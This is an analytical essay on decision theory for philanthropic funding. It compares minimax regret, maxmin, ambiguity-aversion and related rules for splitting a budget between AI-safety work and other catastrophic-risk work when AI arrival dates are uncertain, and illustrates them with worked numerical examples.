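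*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) allows exceptions to splitting for large fixed costs and for moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. Fixed costs matter for funders because a second grant programme needs its own staff and expertise. The split reduces the funder's largest regret from 4 to 2.4, so she should give everything to AI safety if running two programmes instead of one costs her more than 1.6. The moral exception is mainly about patients, who may object when a doctor treats identical people differently, and it doesn't apply to dividing a budget.

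Manski also points out that a planner who splits learns which treatment works better and can use that knowledge for the next group. A funder who splits between timelines gets little of this benefit. She may learn from her pandemic grants how much good such grants do, but she won't learn from them when AI will arrive.

The ends of the funder's range depend on how much she trusts her forecasting model, but her minimax-regret share does not, because the model's figure happens to equal the break-even probability. At 60% confidence instead of 50%, her range would be 24% to 64%, and the share would still be 0.24/0.40, or 60%. If the model's figure were 45%, the share would rise with her confidence, from 65% at 50% confidence to 80% at 80% and 100% at 90%.

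The share also changes little when leverage is uncertain. If the 12 and the 8 could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the probability could be anything from 20% to 70%, AI-safety work could be better by as much as 24 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 15.6, and other-risk work by as much as 16 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = 11.6. The minimax-regret share falls only to 57%, although the largest regret rises to about 6.7. Under square-root returns, with the same uncertainty, the expected-value share could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 99%.

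Real evidence is noisy as well as incomplete. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) separate the two problems in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. Their main example is a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. The foreign estimates contain random error, and even perfect estimates would leave doubt, because the policy might work differently at home. They find that a government that minimises its largest regret should split only if this second kind of doubt exceeds about 1.25 times the standard error of the estimate from the most similar country. Below that threshold, it should adopt the policy everywhere or nowhere, depending on the data.

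If that carries over to AI timelines, random measurement error is no reason to split. The funder's position resembles the government's, with benchmark results as the foreign trials and the arrival of transformative AI as the policy at home. Nobody knows how well benchmark results predict that arrival, and Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with staff records suggests a large gap, which running more benchmark tasks wouldn't close.

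Montiel Olea and colleagues also found two obstacles to settling the matter with decision theory. When the uncertainty is large, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest worst-case regret, and two of them can give different shares for the same data. And in their setting, no rule does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so even eccentric rules can't be eliminated this way. The same is true of the funder's example, where any move from one share to another does better at some probabilities between 20% and 70% and worse at others. So a funder who picks 60% has chosen to judge allocations by their largest regret, and someone who judges them differently has not miscalculated.

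### Maxmin expected value

A funder can also ignore what she might have gained and look only at how badly each allocation could do. Under the maxmin rule, she works out the lowest expected value that each share could have within her range and picks the share whose lowest value is highest. Her expected value is 6.4 − 4s if the probability is 20% and 2.4 + 6s if it is 70%. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

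6.4 − 4s = 2.4 + 6s, so s = 40%

Both are then 4.8. If she gave the whole budget to either side, the lowest value would be 2.4.

The 40% split also gives her 4.8 whether AI comes early (12 × 0.4 from AI-safety grants) or late (8 × 0.6 from other-risk grants). She is fully insured because her result doesn't depend on the probability of early AI. This is why the maxmin share is 40% for any range that includes the break-even probability, while the minimax-regret share depends on where the range ends. The two shares also move in opposite directions when the stakes change.

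Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule a formal foundation. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they have to bet on red or on black. No single probability can explain this, because these people seem to think that the second urn has fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones, which is impossible with 100 balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by saying that people consider many possible mixtures and judge each bet by the mixture that is worst for it.

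They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses this way. Most of the conditions are ordinary, such as ranking all options consistently. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires a person who finds two options equally good to find any mixture of them at least as good as either. The funder splits her budget for this reason. She ranks the two ways of concentrating it equally because both have a worst case of 2.4, and she prefers the 40% mixture because its worst case is 4.8.

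The theorem shows what follows if a person is uncertainty averse, but not whether a funder should be. Its set of probabilities is whatever set explains the person's choices, so it needn't match a range like 20% to 70% that the funder worked out from doubts about a model. The funder needs another reading that Gilboa and Schmeidler allow, in which the set contains the distributions a statistician thinks possible.

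A more serious worry is that the rule can be extremely pessimistic. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that a government which follows it will keep the status quo whatever the data show. If the new policy might be even slightly harmful, its worst case is worse than that of doing nothing, and finite data never rule out harm completely. This result doesn't apply to the funder because she has no safe option, since each kind of work achieves nothing if AI comes at the wrong time. But if she could hold the money back and be sure of getting 5 from it later, she would hold back the entire budget, because 5 is more than 4.8. No new evidence would change her mind as long as 40% stayed within her range.

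### Equal shares under unlimited doubt

The rules so far give 60% and 40%, but people who admit to knowing nothing often divide their money equally. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, show when equal division is best. Their investor has N assets and a best guess at the joint distribution of losses. Because she doesn't trust the guess, she also considers every distribution within a distance κ of it and chooses the portfolio with the lowest worst-case risk. As κ grows without limit, the best portfolio approaches equal shares.

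Their measure of distance, called the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance, treats a probability distribution as a heap of sand. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting how much sand moves and how far. In the simplest version, moving a tenth of the probability by £20 takes as much work as moving all of it by £2.

For a given portfolio, the largest risk within a distance κ is

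risk under the best guess + C × κ × concentration

C is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk. In one version of the theorem, the concentration is the square root of the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 if she holds a single asset and about 0.71 if she divides her money equally between two. When κ is small, her best guess determines the portfolio. When κ is very large, the second term far outweighs the first, and her best choice is the least concentrated portfolio, an equal split.

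Suppose the funder in the example starts with expected values of 5.4 for AI safety and 4.4 for other risks, and measures risk by expected loss alone, so that C is 1. She should give everything to AI safety until κ reaches 1. The share for AI safety then falls to 69% at a κ of 2, 57% at 5 and 54% at 10.

In *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, Michael St. Jules applied the theorem to charitable giving. He concluded that a donor with similarly deep doubts about N charities should consider giving about the same amount to each. He also treated keeping the money as one more option with equally doubtful results, so on this view deep uncertainty would justify keeping only an equal share of it.

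The commenter Flodorner asked why a donor who can't tell charities apart would do better to split than to pick one at random. He suggested that splitting might reduce variance, or that the distance might be defined so that making several options bad at once takes more movement. St. Jules thought the reason was probably variance and that the result might need risk aversion. He also corrected his account to say that the donor doubts a single joint distribution for all the options, not a separate one for each.

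The formula for the largest risk supports Flodorner's second suggestion. If the funder puts everything into one cause, all the allowed movement can go into making that cause worse, and she loses κ. If she splits equally, the movement has to cover both causes, and she loses only 0.71κ. This is true even if she cares only about expected loss, provided she can't hold negative amounts of an option, and a donor can't. If she also dislikes variance, C is larger, so she reaches nearly equal shares at a smaller κ. She must be averse to ambiguity, since she judges every portfolio by the worst distribution in the set. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2025) extends the approach to investors who maximise expected utility.

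St. Jules stressed that the doubts have to be similar across options. He guessed that otherwise the shares might be inversely proportional to the doubts, but suspected that this wouldn't follow, because distance can be measured in several ways. The result does depend on the measure. If the funder is twice as unsure about the value of AI-safety work as about other-risk work, the share for AI safety approaches a third under the simplest distance, as he guessed, but a fifth under the version with squared shares. Pflug and colleagues warn that under another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler distance, their results don't guarantee equal shares. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, add that investors can often estimate the distribution of each separate asset very accurately, which leaves much less doubt than the theorem requires.

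Uncertainty about AI's arrival date also doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions. Even a funder who considered every probability from 0% to 100% would give AI safety 60% under minimax regret and 40% under maxmin. The probability links the two causes, so whenever AI-safety work is worth less, other-risk work is worth more. The theorem drops that link and allows both to become worth less together, by any amount. At a κ of 10, both kinds of grant do net harm in the worst case. Someone who shares DiGiovanni's doubts about the far future may find that realistic, but a funder who is unsure only about dates has no reason to.

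Equal shares also depend on how many options the funder lists, not only on how many views of AI timelines she counts. Pflug and colleagues describe experiments by Benartzi and Thaler in which people who were offered more stock funds for their pensions put more money into stocks. They don't recommend equal shares in general. They claim that an ambiguity-averse investor can rationally choose them, and that this may explain why equal shares do well against more sophisticated methods when the models behind those methods are poor. They also quote Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who split his own pension contributions equally between bonds and equities and said his intention was "to minimize my future regret". By Manski's formula, an equal split does that only if the two possible mistakes are equally large.

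### What the insurance costs

The rules can be compared by what each share yields at the ends of the range and at the best guess of 45%.

| Share for AI safety | Value at 20% | Value at 45% | Value at 70% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 40% (maxmin) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 60% (minimax regret) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
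| All | 2.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 4.0 |

If the 45% forecast is right, the 60% split yields 5.0 when the funder could have had 5.4. The 0.4 she gives up, about 7%, is her insurance premium. On a budget of £10 million, that equals the good that about £740,000 would have done. With the maxmin split, she gives up 0.6. If the 20% forecast is right, the 60% split yields 1.6 more than giving everything to AI safety.

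The premium is only 7% because the best guess is close to break-even. The minimax-regret share depends only on the ends of the range, so with the same range and a best guess of 60%, the split would be the same. It would yield 5.6 instead of the 7.2 she could have had, a premium of 22%.

A funder with a precise credence has no reason to give up even 7%. If she thinks 20% and 70% equally likely, the split has an even chance of gaining 1.6 or losing 2.4 compared with giving everything to AI safety, an average loss of 0.4. Householders also lose money on fire insurance on average, but they buy it because money is worth more to them after a fire. That reason doesn't apply in the example, where returns are constant and each unit of good counts the same.

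Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, makes the same distinction between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. He argues that people should reject risk aversion when other people's welfare is at stake, and that in simple cases a donor does best by giving to one charity. Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, disagrees, arguing that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide one's giving. The bucket argument relies only on the claim about ambiguity. A funder who agrees with Snowden that she should maximise other people's expected welfare may still have no single expected value to maximise.

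A split makes sense only if the funder's range of credible probabilities includes the break-even probability. If she could rule out anything below 45%, AI-safety work would be better across her whole range, and giving everything to it would have no regret and the best worst-case outcome. The minimax-regret formula would give (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.45) = 120%, but Montiel Olea and colleagues use a version that caps this at 100%. If she could instead rule out anything above 35%, she should give everything to other risks.

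The two rules respond very differently to small changes near this boundary. With a range of 41% to 70%, the funder gives everything to AI safety under both. If the lower end falls to 39%, the minimax-regret share falls only to 97%, but the maxmin share falls to 40%. The maxmin funder's shift raises her worst case from 4.68 to 4.8 but lowers her result by 3.6 if 70% is right. This is a strong reason to prefer minimax regret, because nobody can say whether a credible range begins at 39% or 41%.

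### Whose portfolio is insured

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that will kill a whole community unless it is treated. Only one of two treatments works, and nobody knows which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everybody or nobody, while an agency that gives each treatment to half the community will certainly save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. Only the agency can insure against choosing the wrong treatment, because each patient can take only one.

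The funder in the example also controls all the money, whereas a real donor adds to money that others have already divided. A donor with £1,000 who wants the world to be insured should give all of it to whichever side has too little of the total. If she wants 60% of all spending to go to AI safety, she should give the £1,000 to AI safety when the current figure is 30%, and to other risks when it is 80%. If she aims for the maxmin figure of 40%, she should switch sides at that point instead. Her gift is too small to move the total past either target, so she has no reason to split it.

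A single donor doesn't reach this conclusion if she applies minimax regret only to her own choice. Her regret is the difference between the good she did and the most she could have done with her own money. Other people's spending does the same amount of good in both cases, so it cancels out. She would give £600 to AI safety and £400 to other risks even if everyone else had given everything to AI safety. This does no harm if every donor follows the same rule with the same range, because 60% of the total then goes to AI safety too. If other donors don't, she has limited her own regret without reducing the world's exposure to a wrong forecast.

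Philosophers have criticised that kind of concern with one's own record. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue that people who are risk averse about the difference they personally make can collectively defeat their own purposes. Suppose 1,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 50% chance of saving three. If each wants to be sure of making a difference, they will save 1,000 lives. If they all gamble, they will save about 1,500, and almost certainly more than 1,000. *Better difference-making views* replies that modified versions of such preferences can avoid the objections, though it accepts that some of the objections also apply to ambiguity aversion.

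Having many donors doesn't protect AI safety funding in this way, because transformative AI will arrive early or late for all of them at once. If they all bet on early arrival and it comes late, they all lose. That is a good reason for someone to manage how the total is divided. Large foundations are in the best position to do it, since their own grants are a large part of the total and they can often see what others fund. Donors who disagree about dates also help spread the total without meaning to. If half the money belongs to people who are confident that AI will come early and half to people who are confident that it won't, the total is split equally although no one is hedging.

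A small donor still has to decide which total to look at. If she counts what governments spend on public health and arms control, AI safety is probably underfunded. If she counts only the people who work on the AI transition, Ord thinks they already lean heavily towards early arrival, so slower projects may have too little. She can leave the judgement to a larger fund she trusts to watch the total. Otherwise, she should give everything to the side she thinks is underfunded.

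## Decision rules that accept imprecise probabilities

Minimax regret allocates 60% of the funder's budget to AI safety and maxmin allocates 40%, but neither rule needs a single best-guess probability. Critics of fixed funding shares base their main reply on such rules. A funder can use one to calculate how much to spend on AI safety as insurance, and recalculate whenever the stakes change.

The reply is not decisive because people disagree about which rule to use. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have proposed many, and some eliminate almost no options.

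### Rules under which every share is permissible

The philosopher Isaac Levi counted an option as acceptable only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability that the person takes seriously. Levi called this condition E-admissibility and added others that depend on the person's values. In the example, every share for AI safety is E-admissible, because at a probability of 40% all divisions of the budget have the same expected value, 4.8.

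Under maximality, a looser condition associated with the statistician Peter Walley, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. No share has a higher expected value than another at every probability in the funder's range, so she may again choose any of them.

E-admissibility and maximality give different answers if the funder considers only two probabilities, Ord's 20% and the 50% that stood for Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, and none in between. Giving everything to other risks is best at 20%, giving everything to AI safety is best at 50%, and no split is best at either. Under E-admissibility she must therefore give everything to one or the other, while under maximality she may still split. A defender of splitting as insurance needs either maximality or a reason to include the probabilities between 20% and 50%.

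In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) criticises maximality because it can permit an option that no probability favours. He still tends to prefer it to E-admissibility, partly because it permits a common response to ambiguity that E-admissibility rules out. In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense if there are fewer than 30 black balls and the second if there are more than 30, so no single proportion supports both.

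Diminishing returns narrow the choice a little. With the square-root returns used earlier, both conditions exclude shares for AI safety below about 12% or above about 92%.

### Good enough across the range

Robust satisficing is the search for an option that is good enough in as many circumstances as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, proposed it as an alternative to maximising utility when the uncertainty is severe. Suppose the funder regards an expected value of 4 as good enough. Her expected values at the two ends of her range, 6.4 − 4s and 2.4 + 6s, must then both be at least 4:

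6.4 − 4s ≥ 4 gives s ≤ 60%

2.4 + 6s ≥ 4 gives s ≥ 27%

Any share from 27% to 60% is good enough at every probability in her range, but this result depends heavily on the threshold. At 4.5 the acceptable shares run from 35% to 47.5%, and at 4.8 only 40% is acceptable. Above 4.8, no share is good enough across the whole range, so she has to choose the one that is good enough over the widest part of it. At a threshold of 5, she would go from splitting the budget to giving all of it to AI safety, which meets the threshold at every probability from about 42% to 70%.

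To compare widths, she has to count every point in the range equally. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, worry that this brings back the precise credence she said she didn't have. If the equal weights are probabilities of probabilities, she can average the range and get a credence of exactly 45%. One answer is that no probability in the set is the true one, so the size of a group of them isn't the chance that the group contains the truth. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

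They also treat each probability as a voter on a committee, who judges the options using that probability. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first-place votes wins, so similar options can split their support. If 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mix wins, but if there are two slightly different mixes, the tax can win with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter supports every option it finds good enough, so the two mixes needn't split the vote.

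This advantage depends on a fixed threshold. Policy analysts usually define "good enough" as low regret, and regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme in AI safety that is worth 18 if AI comes early but does 10 units of harm if it comes late. If the probability of early AI is 45%, the programme is worth only 2.6, well below the alternatives. If the probability is 70%, it is worth 9.6, more than the 8.4 that was previously the most the funder could achieve. Adding the programme therefore raises her minimax-regret share for ordinary AI-safety work from 60% to 72%, even though the programme itself gets nothing. Her maxmin share stays at 40%, and the shares from 27% to 60% still meet the fixed threshold.

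Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, which they think suits catastrophic risks better. If scientists found that a runaway greenhouse effect was about to make the Earth uninhabitable and that it was too late to prevent this, no choice would have any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Machina and Siniscalchi's survey of the field, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), covers numerous models of ambiguity aversion. In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed one that lets a person dislike ambiguity mildly or strongly. The funder works out the expected value of a share at each probability she takes seriously. She converts each expected value into a score, using a curve φ that makes losses at the bottom count for more than gains at the top. She then averages the scores, giving each probability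 a weight w:

score of s = w₁ φ(EV at p₁) + w₂ φ(EV at p₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as maximising expected value at the average probability. Suppose she gives equal weight to 20% and 70%. With a logarithmic φ, she maximises log(6.4 − 4s) + log(2.4 + 6s), and the best share for AI safety is 60%. With a more sharply curved φ, such as −1/v⁹ for an expected value of v, the best share is 42%. The share approaches the maxmin figure of 40% as φ curves more sharply, and rises to 100% as φ straightens.

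The funder therefore has to choose how much she dislikes ambiguity, and facts about AI don't determine that choice. She also needs the weights, so smooth ambiguity aversion doesn't help someone who, like DiGiovanni, thinks no choice of weights is justified. It suits someone who has weights but doesn't want to rely on the average they produce.

### Robust decision making

Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making around 2000. They simulate a policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology. They simulated people choosing how to use energy, set plausible ranges for the quantities they couldn't pin down, and picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent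 the possibilities. They then varied the five most important quantities and measured each policy's regret. Taxes with subsidies did better than taxes alone when high climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions about learning and returns to scale were each at least moderately likely.

Analysts then search for futures in which the favoured policy does badly, and may design new policies in response. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where early results might suggest a new arrangement of walls to test.

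A funder could do the same with arrival dates. Suppose she plans to give AI safety 60%, and her leverage figures could each be twice as high as she thinks. On the original figures, her regret never exceeds 2.4. It exceeds 3 in two kinds of future:

- AI-safety work is worth 24 instead of 12, and the probability of early arrival is above 48%.
- Other-risk work is worth 16 instead of 8, and the probability of early arrival is below 39%.

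This shows her which uncertainties threaten the plan. More research on leverage would be useful, and so might an extra option, such as holding back a tenth of the budget until the results come in. But the analysis doesn't give her a funding share. Lempert and his colleagues present the method as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for the decision maker to consider. They also recommend robust satisficing, so a funder who wants a number from them still has to choose a threshold.

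### What a split can insure

Lara Buchak's work on charitable giving shows which doubts a funder can reduce by splitting her money. Buchak mostly uses α-maximin, under which a person values each option at a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected value, with weight α on the highest. A person with α below one half is averse to ambiguity. With α at one quarter, the funder gives AI safety 40%, as under maxmin. With α between 0.4 and 0.5, the funder is still averse to ambiguity but gives everything to AI safety.

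In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good. The donor thinks the probability of the better result is somewhere between 25% and 75% for each charity. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5. If the two probabilities must add up to 100%, splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3. If both probabilities could be low together, splitting gives the same range of 2.5 to 3.5, so the donor gains nothing by it.

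Uncertainty about when AI will arrive fits the favourable case perfectly, since a low probability of early arrival is a high probability of late arrival. Uncertainty about leverage does not, because AI-safety grants and pandemic grants could both achieve half as much as the funder expects, and no division of the money between them protects her from that. Separate budgets for different timelines protect her if she is wrong about the date, but not if neither programme works.

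Buchak also compares a programme that reliably does a small amount of good, such as distributing bed nets, with one that reduces the risk of catastrophe by an uncertain amount. If both do the same good on average, an ambiguity-averse donor should prefer the reliable programme. A funder who splits money between timelines because she dislikes ambiguity therefore has some reason to move money from both to reliable programmes. A risk-averse donor, who gives more weight to the worst outcomes, should prefer the programme that reduces the risk of catastrophe. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes, those of the people they want to help, or some objectively correct attitude.

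### Swapping the stakes

Changing the stakes is the simplest test of the reply. Suppose AI-safety work is now worth 8 if AI comes early, and other-risk work is worth 12 if it comes late. The probability of early AI still ranges from 20% to 70%, but the break-even probability rises from 40% to 60%. Giving AI safety a share s of the budget then has an expected value of 9.6 − 8s if the probability is 20% and 3.6 + 2s if it is 70%.

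| Rule | Share for AI safety, original stakes | Share for AI safety, swapped stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Minimax regret | 60% | 20% |
| Maxmin | 40% | 60% |
| α-maximin, α of one quarter | 40% | 0% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, logarithmic | 60% | 0% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, −1/v⁹ | 42% | 53% |
| Robust satisficing, threshold of 4 | 27% to 60% | 20% to 70% |
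| E-admissibility | Any | Any |
| Maximality | Any | Any |

Every rule in the table that recommends a single share recommends a different one after the swap. A funder who fixed the share at 60% would match minimax regret before the swap but maxmin after it.

The rules also differ on whether AI safety should gain or lose funding. Under minimax regret, the funder compares how much good she could lose through each mistake. She could now lose up to 8 per unit of budget by neglecting other risks, up from 4, and up to 2 by neglecting AI safety, down from 6, so she moves money away from AI safety. Under maxmin, she wants to do as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. AI-safety work now does less good per unit of budget, so she has to put more money into it. Under smooth ambiguity aversion, the direction depends on how strongly she dislikes ambiguity.

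Maxmin here gives a kind of work more money because it has become less effective, which seems odd unless the aim is full insurance. A household that wants the same income whichever of its two earners loses a job would likewise spend more on the policy that pays out less per pound of premium.

### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers reject the whole family of rules. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks how a person with an imprecise credence would respond to two bets offered in quick succession. In terms of AI timelines, the bets could be:

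- **Bet A:** lose $10 if AI comes early, win $15 if it comes late.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if AI comes early, lose $10 if it comes late.

Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 for certain. The funder expects to gain $10 on bet A if the probability of early arrival is 20%, but to lose $2.50 if it is 70%. She expects to lose $5 on bet B at 20%, and to gain $7.50 at 70%. E-admissibility and maximality both allow her to refuse A and then refuse B, passing up a sure $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this if she knew both bets were coming, and he concludes that rational credences must be precise.

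Elga considers several repairs. The funder could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 45%. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 on early arrival at exactly $45, and he sees no point in refusing a precise credence while accepting precise betting odds. She could narrow her range to fit each choice she makes, but then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Then whether she may refuse B would depend on whether someone offered her A earlier, which makes no difference to anything she cares about.

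In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga withdrew part of his argument, accepting that it does not work against maxmin. A maxmin funder who looks ahead sees that if she accepts A, she will then accept B to guarantee the $5, and that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B. She therefore accepts both. Sahlin and Weirich had defended maxmin in this way in *Unsharp sharpness*. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue more broadly that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Levi had already accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, since he did not think rationality required acting on the same probability every time.

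The problem also disappears if the funder considers both bets as one decision. Accepting both is worth $5 more than refusing both at every probability, so even maximality rules out refusing both. Critics of buckets want funders to allocate the whole budget together, which avoids Elga's trap. A foundation that makes grants over many years can't always do this, because it doesn't know what opportunities will come next.

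Elga's argument wouldn't help a defender of buckets even if it succeeded, because the case for buckets depends on the funder having no reliable probability. Some effective altruists already use Elga's argument against other appeals to imprecise credences. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites it as a reason not to worry about arguments from unawareness like DiGiovanni's.

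### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that ambiguity-averse people can care about irrelevant sunk costs or avoid information, which most economists would consider absurd. Ellsberg's urn shows how a person can come to refuse information. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin chooser can bet on winning $100 if the ball drawn is black or yellow, or $100 if it is red or yellow. She chooses the first bet because its expected value is $67 whatever the mix, while the second could be worth as little as $33 if there are no yellow balls.

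Suppose a helper looks at the ball and offers to tell her, before she commits to a bet, whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. The chance of red is now at least one in three, while the chance of black could be zero, so she switches to red. Hearing the answer therefore turns her bet into red or yellow, which has a worst case of $33. Because she can foresee this, she would pay up to $33 at the start to keep the helper from telling her.

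A maxmin funder could in principle have the same reason to avoid a free forecast of AI progress. Mogensen notes that maximality permits people to avoid free information in such cases but, unlike maxmin, never requires them to. The funder could also make a complete plan and stick to it, although Elga's objection to plans would then apply. Economists haven't settled how serious the problem is. *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) described the dispute over Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism as part of a "hot" debate.

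This objection counts against maxmin as a general theory of rational choice, but it isn't a reason to prefer fixed shares. A funder with fixed shares never changes how she divides her budget between timelines in response to a forecast, even a free one, while a maxmin funder ignores information only in some unusual cases.

### Donors who can't rank causes

Mogensen raises a different problem, that maximality may give a donor almost no guidance about where to give. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, with the Against Malaria Foundation. By GiveWell's 2018 estimates, the Against Malaria Foundation needs between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good as saving a young child's life. If only the direct effects count, the Against Malaria Foundation looks like the easy choice.

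Saving lives also affects population size, economic growth and the environment, each of which could slightly change the chance of human extinction. Researchers disagree about whether preventing child deaths raises or lowers population in the long run, and about whether a larger population would be good. Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, so tiny changes in that risk could outweigh the direct benefits of saving lives. Mogensen thinks the evidence is poor enough that some reasonable probabilities favour giving to Make-A-Wish over buying bed nets. Under maximality, a donor then has no obligation to prefer bed nets.

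He doubts that work aimed directly at reducing existential risk would do better, because there is so little evidence that it works. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruists are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them while taking the uncertainty seriously.

Defenders of maximality can reply that a rule shouldn't produce a ranking when the evidence doesn't support one. But if a donor can't rank AI safety or pandemic preparedness above granting a wish, she also can't show that she ought to insure against a wrong arrival date. Maximality makes insurance optional, so it can't support step 5 of the argument for buckets, which requires her to insure. Funders who want a stronger conclusion need a stricter rule, or have to give some weight to judgement about which long-term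 effects are likely.

### Whether disagreement protects a fixed share

The rules give such different answers that a defender of buckets may feel entitled to fall back on a simple fixed share. E-admissibility and maximality offer some support for this. If other-risk work is worth 8 in the late case, both rules permit an even split as long as AI-safety work is worth between about 3.4 and 32 in the early case. Many changes in opportunities would fall within that ninefold range. An even split also meets the robust-satisficing threshold of 4 both before and after the swap.

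But E-admissibility and maximality also permit giving everything to AI safety, or nothing, so they give the funder no reason to choose an even split or to keep to it. If AI-safety work is worth 40 in the early case, it is the better use of money at every probability in the range, and every rule in the table except robust satisficing gives it the whole budget. Robust satisficing with a threshold of 4 still permits any share above about 6%. However, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the threshold only to exclude options, then discarding any remaining option that is worse than another at every probability in the range. A funder who does this also gives AI safety the whole budget.

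A funder who can't choose between the rules might average their answers. Averaging the minimax-regret and maxmin shares gives 50% with the original stakes and 40% after the swap. If she also includes expected value at 45%, the average drops from 67% to 27%. The average still changes with the stakes, so doubt about which rule to use isn't a reason to ignore the stakes.

A maxmin funder, who cares only about her worst case, loses least from an even split. It guarantees her an expected value of 4.4 with the original stakes and 4.6 after the swap, compared with a best possible guarantee of 4.8 in both cases. A funder who minimises her largest regret loses much more after the swap, when that regret is 4 with an even split and 1.6 with the best share. Even the maxmin funder does better by recalculating, unless that costs more than the small amount she would gain.

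Given this reply, a funder who wants a fixed share needs an argument for it other than deep uncertainty. But the reply doesn't show that the funder should give AI safety any particular share, such as 60% or 40%. Critics of buckets who speak of "the" right decision rule claim more than anyone has established.

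## What fixed shares cost when the disagreement is about facts

Some reasons funders give for buckets have nothing to do with unreliable probabilities, such as Karnofsky's argument about fairness. In his 2016 essay, he asked readers to imagine people whose values differ so deeply that no amount of learning would reconcile them. For example, some care about animals as much as about humans, and others don't care about animals at all. They negotiate over how to use their money before any of them knows how much each will have, a version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. He thought they would agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the rest should put some of it into the causes that matter most to each of them, up to a point of diminishing returns. He guessed that ten times the money does twice the good, so the rich person would lose only half of what she could have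 achieved by her own standards, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

### Whether fairness between values extends to dates

People who value every reduction in catastrophic risk equally could still gain from a bargain like Karnofsky's if they persistently disagree about facts, such as AI timelines. Suppose returns follow the square-root formula, one person puts the chance of early arrival at 70% and another at 20%, and a coin toss will give one of them the whole budget. If the winner spends it by her own forecast, the first person expects 7.0 units of good from the toss and the second expects 5.5. If they agree beforehand that the winner will split the budget evenly between AI safety and other risks, they expect 7.6 and 6.2.

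But people who share a scale of value can do better by agreeing to spend the money as if the chance of early arrival were 45%, the average of their forecasts, and to recalculate if opportunities change. Suppose AI-safety work and work on other risks are equally likely to be the one that doubles in value before anyone spends anything. The first person then expects 12.5 from the recalculated split rather than 11.5 from the even split, and the second expects 9.5 rather than 9.3. People with different values would find it harder to agree on such a rule, because they would first have to decide how many hens' lives are worth one human life.

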